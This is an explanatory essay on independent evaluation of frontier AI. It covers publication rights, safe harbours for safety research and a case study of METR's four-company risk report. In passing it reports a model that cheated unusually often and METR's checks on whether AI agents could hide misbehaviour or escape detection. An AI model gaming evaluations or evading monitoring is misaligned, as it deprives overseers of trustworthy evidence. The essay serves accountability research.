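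Much would depend on the Under Secretary, who would license the verifiers and settle disputes over redactions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions, although the Under Secretary would have to write the main rules within 180 days. States couldn't easily fill the gaps because, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would stop them from adding new obligations on auditing and transparency about catastrophic risks, and it is aimed at laws such as SB 53. If Congress passed the bill without giving evaluators a right to publish, a state that tried to require one would probably be challenged in court.

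### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company committed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, and an independent external auditor or evaluator. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a committee of independent directors would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

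Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and puts no agency in charge. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it doesn't name the auditors or set detailed standards for what they must test. The accord also gives auditors no right to publish. A company could keep its promise by hiring an evaluator, retaining a full veto over publication, and showing the report only to its directors. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump told reporters the companies were "going to be policing each other". Competitors have a reason to expose each other's failures, but they can't do so without seeing the findings.

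| Rule | Legal force | Who publishes the findings | Evaluator's right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but helps to show compliance with the AI Act | The evaluator, where its contract allows | No general right. Companies promise not to retaliate against certain evaluators who test released models. |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | The company reports how far outsiders took part. | None |
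| FRONTIER Act | A bill | The company, with redactions, within 30 days | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nobody has to. The board committee receives the reports. | None |

### The evaluators' own terms

Evaluators have tried to fill the gap themselves. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter on embedded evaluation, according to Reuters. The letter's main demands are independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. It deals with the contract more directly than the evaluators' other proposals do.

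METR's October proposal focuses on what the public needs to know. METR wants to examine a company's internal incidents, whether training might hide evidence of worse misbehaviour, whether the company's AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. It asks for private interviews, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Naming the questions in advance makes a narrow agreement easier to recognise. When OpenAI agreed to let METR study one training run, readers could compare that with what METR had asked for.

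The forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. It can commit the evaluators that adopt it, but not the companies whose products they evaluate. Governments have also started to write guidance. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), written for third-party evaluators, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. A negotiator can cite such guidance, but a sponsor can ignore it.

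A shared standard could work as trial registration did if the leading evaluators all refused to accept less. Medical journals could insist on registration because researchers badly wanted to publish in them. AI companies need any particular evaluator much less, and new evaluators have little bargaining power. In November, four established evaluators accepted terms from OpenAI that fell well short of the broad access in the letter. They may have been right to accept those terms, but it will be harder for the next evaluator to insist on more. A standard would be more effective if buyers or regulators gave no weight to reports produced on weaker terms.

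### Testing without the company's agreement

Researchers can avoid a confidentiality contract by testing a released product without the company's permission. They still risk a lawsuit or the loss of their accounts, because the terms of service may forbid the behaviour they need to test. A safe harbour protects them from these consequences if they meet certain conditions.

In March 2024, more than 200 researchers asked AI companies for a safe harbor, a commitment not to ban or sue people for good-faith safety research. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* describes their complaint that companies applied rules against misuse so broadly that auditors feared bans or legal action. The researchers also wanted a direct way to report flaws. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance said that without one, researchers could have an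 impact only through "gotcha" moments that embarrassed the company.

A company can end a study without going to court, so protection from lawsuits isn't enough. Suppose a researcher plans to send a model 300 requests for help with stealing passwords, to measure how often it refuses. If an automatic filter closes the account after 40 requests, the study is over, even though the researcher has broken no law and nobody has sued. In August 2021, Facebook similarly disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers. It cited users' privacy and its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, but the commission replied that the settlement did not rule out exceptions for research in good faith.

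American law gives outside researchers only partial protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It also covers only security research, so it may not help someone who tests whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women.

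The main objection is that a company can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker. Someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be doing research, and the instructions might be in use by the time the company had checked. Companies also have to protect other customers' data, and a published method for defeating safeguards can spread before the safeguards are repaired. These are good reasons to set conditions on testing. Researchers could register in advance, use a marked account and keep dangerous outputs private. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, a company could reasonably require approval before testing.

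If the company alone decides who counts as a researcher, it can exclude its critics. A university or public body could approve applicants instead, and the company could still suspend an account in an emergency if it promptly explained why and allowed an appeal. The conditions in the EU code are a reasonable starting point. Under the code, evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse customers' data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat.

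A safe harbour wouldn't give evaluators access to unreleased models or internal records, and it wouldn't free them from an NDA they had already signed. An organisation that does both confidential and public testing should give the public tests to people who have never seen the sponsor's secrets, and keep records that prove it. That would make it much harder for the sponsor to argue that a published result came from confidential information.

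## Judging a published evaluation

Few of these rules bind anyone yet, so readers still have to work out for themselves how much control the sponsor had over a report. Six questions cover most of it, in roughly the order in which the sponsor's control enters:

1. Who chose the evaluator, and who paid?
2. What could the evaluator see, and for how long?
3. Who holds the evidence now?
4. Who could stop or delay publication?
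5. What did the sponsor remove, and which conclusions did it support?
6. Which other evaluations began but never reached the public?

A fee from the company doesn't disqualify a report. In medicine, company funding is associated with more favourable results, but an evaluator that refuses fees may still need the company's permission to access the product. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that AI companies control the terms whether they invite an evaluator or hire one. They also cite a concern that wouldn't show up in a statement of fees, which is that evaluators and AI company staff often move in the same circles and share the same views about which risks matter.

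Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues divide an evaluator's access into access to the model, information about it, and time. An evaluator can have plenty of one and little of another. Access to the model ranges from sending it questions and reading its answers to inspecting its inner workings and training it further. Apollo Research and the British government's AI institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Any faults found in a short test still count, but if it finds none, it may have ended too soon.

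Readers should also check whether the evaluator tested the product they plan to use. Kalkar and colleagues propose limiting each finding to the version, uses and conditions named in the report. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are of much use outside the specific settings of the test.

The strength of a published evaluation as evidence depends mainly on whether anyone could check the result a year later. Kalkar and colleagues describe a Michigan state agency that relied on an outside developer for data about its own automated system for unemployment claims. When the state's auditors asked for the data, the agency couldn't provide a credible, complete and timely response. A company that builds a product on someone else's AI model could easily be in the same position.

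"No redactions" is less reassuring if the sponsor could veto the whole report, because the evaluator may have dropped a passage to get the rest approved. Evaluations that were never published are the hardest to find out about, since a published report rarely mentions them. The evaluator's list of past work is a good place to start looking, along with anything the sponsor announced before the results came in.

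### When the answer is missing

When a paper doesn't say who controlled its findings, the reason is usually mundane. The authors may not have thought readers would care about the contract, or the contract may itself be confidential. The omission doesn't show that the sponsor bought the result.

If a report doesn't mention a restriction on publishing, readers can infer almost nothing about whether there was one. Most of the drug trial articles that Kasenda and colleagues checked left out a restriction that did exist. It is sensible to assume that the usual terms for that kind of work applied. For tests of unreleased AI models, those terms have often required the sponsor's approval to publish.

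Missing answers matter more when the findings are favourable. OpenAI could have blocked METR's report that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often, but that power doesn't make the finding less believable. When an evaluator reports no problem and doesn't explain what it could see, the company's power to block publication is a good reason to doubt the result. This rule of thumb works less well when an unfavourable finding also advertises the product, as an AI company may not mind a report that its model is alarmingly capable.

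An evaluation's results should list gaps in access separately. Kalkar and colleagues want reports to distinguish what passed, what failed and what the evaluator couldn't assess, and to treat "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding records. For example, suppose an evaluator plans 40 checks of a company's safeguards, but the company withholds the logs for 12. If 26 of the other 28 pass, the evaluator could truthfully write that 93% of completed checks passed. But the pass rate for all 40 could be anywhere from 65% to 95%, depending on what the missing logs contain.

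Sometimes a reader can ask the evaluator, as one did before Sato listed what was missing from METR's GPT-5 report. A refusal may not mean much, though, because METR (2026) warns its staff not to confirm even that it lacks access to something.

### The Canadian guidance

ISED's guidance on what evaluators should share covers much that these six questions leave out. It asks evaluators to disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflicts of interest. The guidance is part of a series by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

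The advice on uncertainty is especially useful. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may not be any better. If 6 of 50 smoke alarms fail to sound, the same calculation gives a failure rate of about 6% to 24%, so a buyer would have little reason to prefer a product that failed 4 times in 50.

Like the six questions, ISED's guidance covers conflicts of interest and which version the evaluator tested. It doesn't cover who could stop publication, what the sponsor removed, or which evaluations went unreported. It discusses withholding information only as the evaluator's own decision, for example to keep questions about weapons from people who might misuse them. A reader who notices that information is missing also needs to know whether the evaluator or the sponsor withheld it.

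An evaluator could therefore follow all of the guidance even if the sponsor released the report only because the result was good. An evaluator could also answer all six questions well and still have used a test that measures the wrong thing, so readers need both lists. ISED expects evaluators to use standard reporting templates more, and a template could easily include a line for each of the three missing subjects.

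### METR's report on four AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is a good evaluation to practise on because METR described the terms it worked under in unusual detail. METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March.

METR could read the unedited reasoning of the companies' internal models. According to Charnock and colleagues, the companies also answered a detailed questionnaire that METR designed about what the models could do and how the companies used and monitored them. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. Finally, METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. The draft was sent as notice and not for approval, though METR made minor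 edits for accuracy and added some information in response to the companies' comments.

METR took no money from the companies but used free tokens, which is the usual arrangement. It had broad access to models but depended on the companies for much of the other information. METR's executive summary doesn't cover which records it may keep, so readers can't tell from it whether METR could defend a disputed detail later.

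No company could block the public report, and METR called this a "meaningful improvement" on earlier arrangements. But each company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, which gave it something close to a veto over that part of the evidence. METR noted a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that companies had removed, without any note in the text, a number of interesting details that supported its key claims. This is consistent with the statement at the top of the report that nothing else important to the conclusions was missing, but a reader who stopped there would probably underestimate how much the companies had removed.

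The report came out 64 days after the assessment period ended. The companies' notice accounts for seven of those days. METR's summary gives no dates for the private reports or the approvals, so outsiders can't tell how much of the remaining time went to METR's writing and how much to the companies' reviews.

METR also wrote that its reliance on strong working relationships with companies had affected the project. This reliance was one reason METR let companies leave silently, and it made METR slower to object to redactions. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, which makes the report less useful to anyone choosing between them. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

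Any careful editor might cut such a claim, but METR doesn't say whether it held flattering claims to the same standard. If it had five weak flattering claims and five weak unflattering ones, and dropped only the unflattering ones, the report would favour the companies even if it contained no false sentences.

METR stood by its claims and conclusions. It didn't argue for this separately, but its account of the process contains several reasons. The companies had no right to approve the text, METR had more direct access and more editorial independence than in its earlier evaluations, and the claims it dropped were not central. METR also conceded that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose.

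These are good reasons to believe that the conclusions are METR's own. They can't show how far the relationships affected its judgement, because METR was judging itself. Its other work offers some outside evidence. In the May review, published only eleven days earlier, METR faulted the evidence in Anthropic's risk report, so it was willing to criticise one of the four companies in public while working with it.

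Readers who rely on a summary may miss these terms. In its *Progress Report* (2026), an update for supporters, METR wrote that its deep access had let it put limits on the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". That may be a fair comment on the technical work, but the update doesn't mention silent exit or the companies' control over non-public facts.

The answers can also change between reports by the same evaluator. For its August report on the Hugging Face incident, METR agreed in advance to answer seven questions, took no payment and gave OpenAI redaction rights, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. In November, Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates of the company's progress, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly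 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A reader who trusted METR's earlier statement about redactions would still need to check the November one.

### What silent exit hides

Under the pilot's terms, a company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR doesn't disclose in its executive summary whether any company did. The four companies named in the report may therefore not be all that started, though the omission isn't evidence that any left.

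A hypothetical example shows how much withdrawals can matter. Suppose 100 companies begin an evaluation and 20 of them have a serious problem. Ten of those 20 leave before publication, as do four of the other 80, perhaps because they are short of staff. The evaluator publishes reports on the remaining 86 companies, of which 10, or about 12%, have a problem. Announcing the exits would identify 14 companies, of which 10, or about 71%, have a problem.

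In general, let *p* be the share of companies with a problem, *a* the share of those that leave, and *b* the share of the other companies that leave. Then:

- Share of published reports that concern a company with a problem: *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)] = 0.10 / 0.86 ≈ 12%
- Share of exits that concern a company with a problem: *pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*] = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 71%

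The results depend heavily on the assumptions, and nobody outside the process knows the true rates.

| Companies with a problem | Exit rate with a problem | Exit rate without one | Published reports that concern a problem company | Exits that concern a problem company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 5% | 12% | 71% |
| 20% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% | 14% | 33% |
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 3% | 82% |
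| 5% | 50% | 5% | 3% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 34% | 91% |

If healthy companies and companies with a serious problem leave equally often, an exit is no evidence either way. Even when companies with a problem are much more likely to leave, most exits are by healthy companies if those companies also leave often or if serious problems are rare.

Silent exit makes published reports misleading about the whole industry, but not about the single company each one covers. In the first example, a reader who judged the industry by the published reports would put the rate of serious problems at 12% when it is 20%. But a company that stayed to the end really is less likely to have a problem than the average company that started.

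A reader also shouldn't become very suspicious of a company just because no report on it exists. If there are another 100 companies that the evaluator never approached, 20 of them with a problem, an outsider can't distinguish them from the 14 that left. Of these 114 companies without a report, 30 have a problem. That is about 26%, only slightly above the 20% a reader would have assumed anyway, so a company with a problem can leave silently without drawing much suspicion.

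Announcing exits would help only if companies still took part. If the publicity persuaded the 10 companies that left with a problem to stay, the evaluator would report on all 20 companies that had one. But if those 10 refused to start, it would again publish 86 reports, 10 of them on companies with a problem, and readers would be no better informed. Announcements would also cast suspicion on the 4 companies that left for innocent reasons. METR may have been right to offer silent exit in a first attempt, when announcing exits could have meant fewer participants.

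A fairer approach is to name the participants before anyone has seen a result, much as drug companies must register a trial before the first patient enrols. A company that left could then explain why in public. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If any of the four companies listed in the first report is missing from the next one, readers can ask METR whether it invited that company again.
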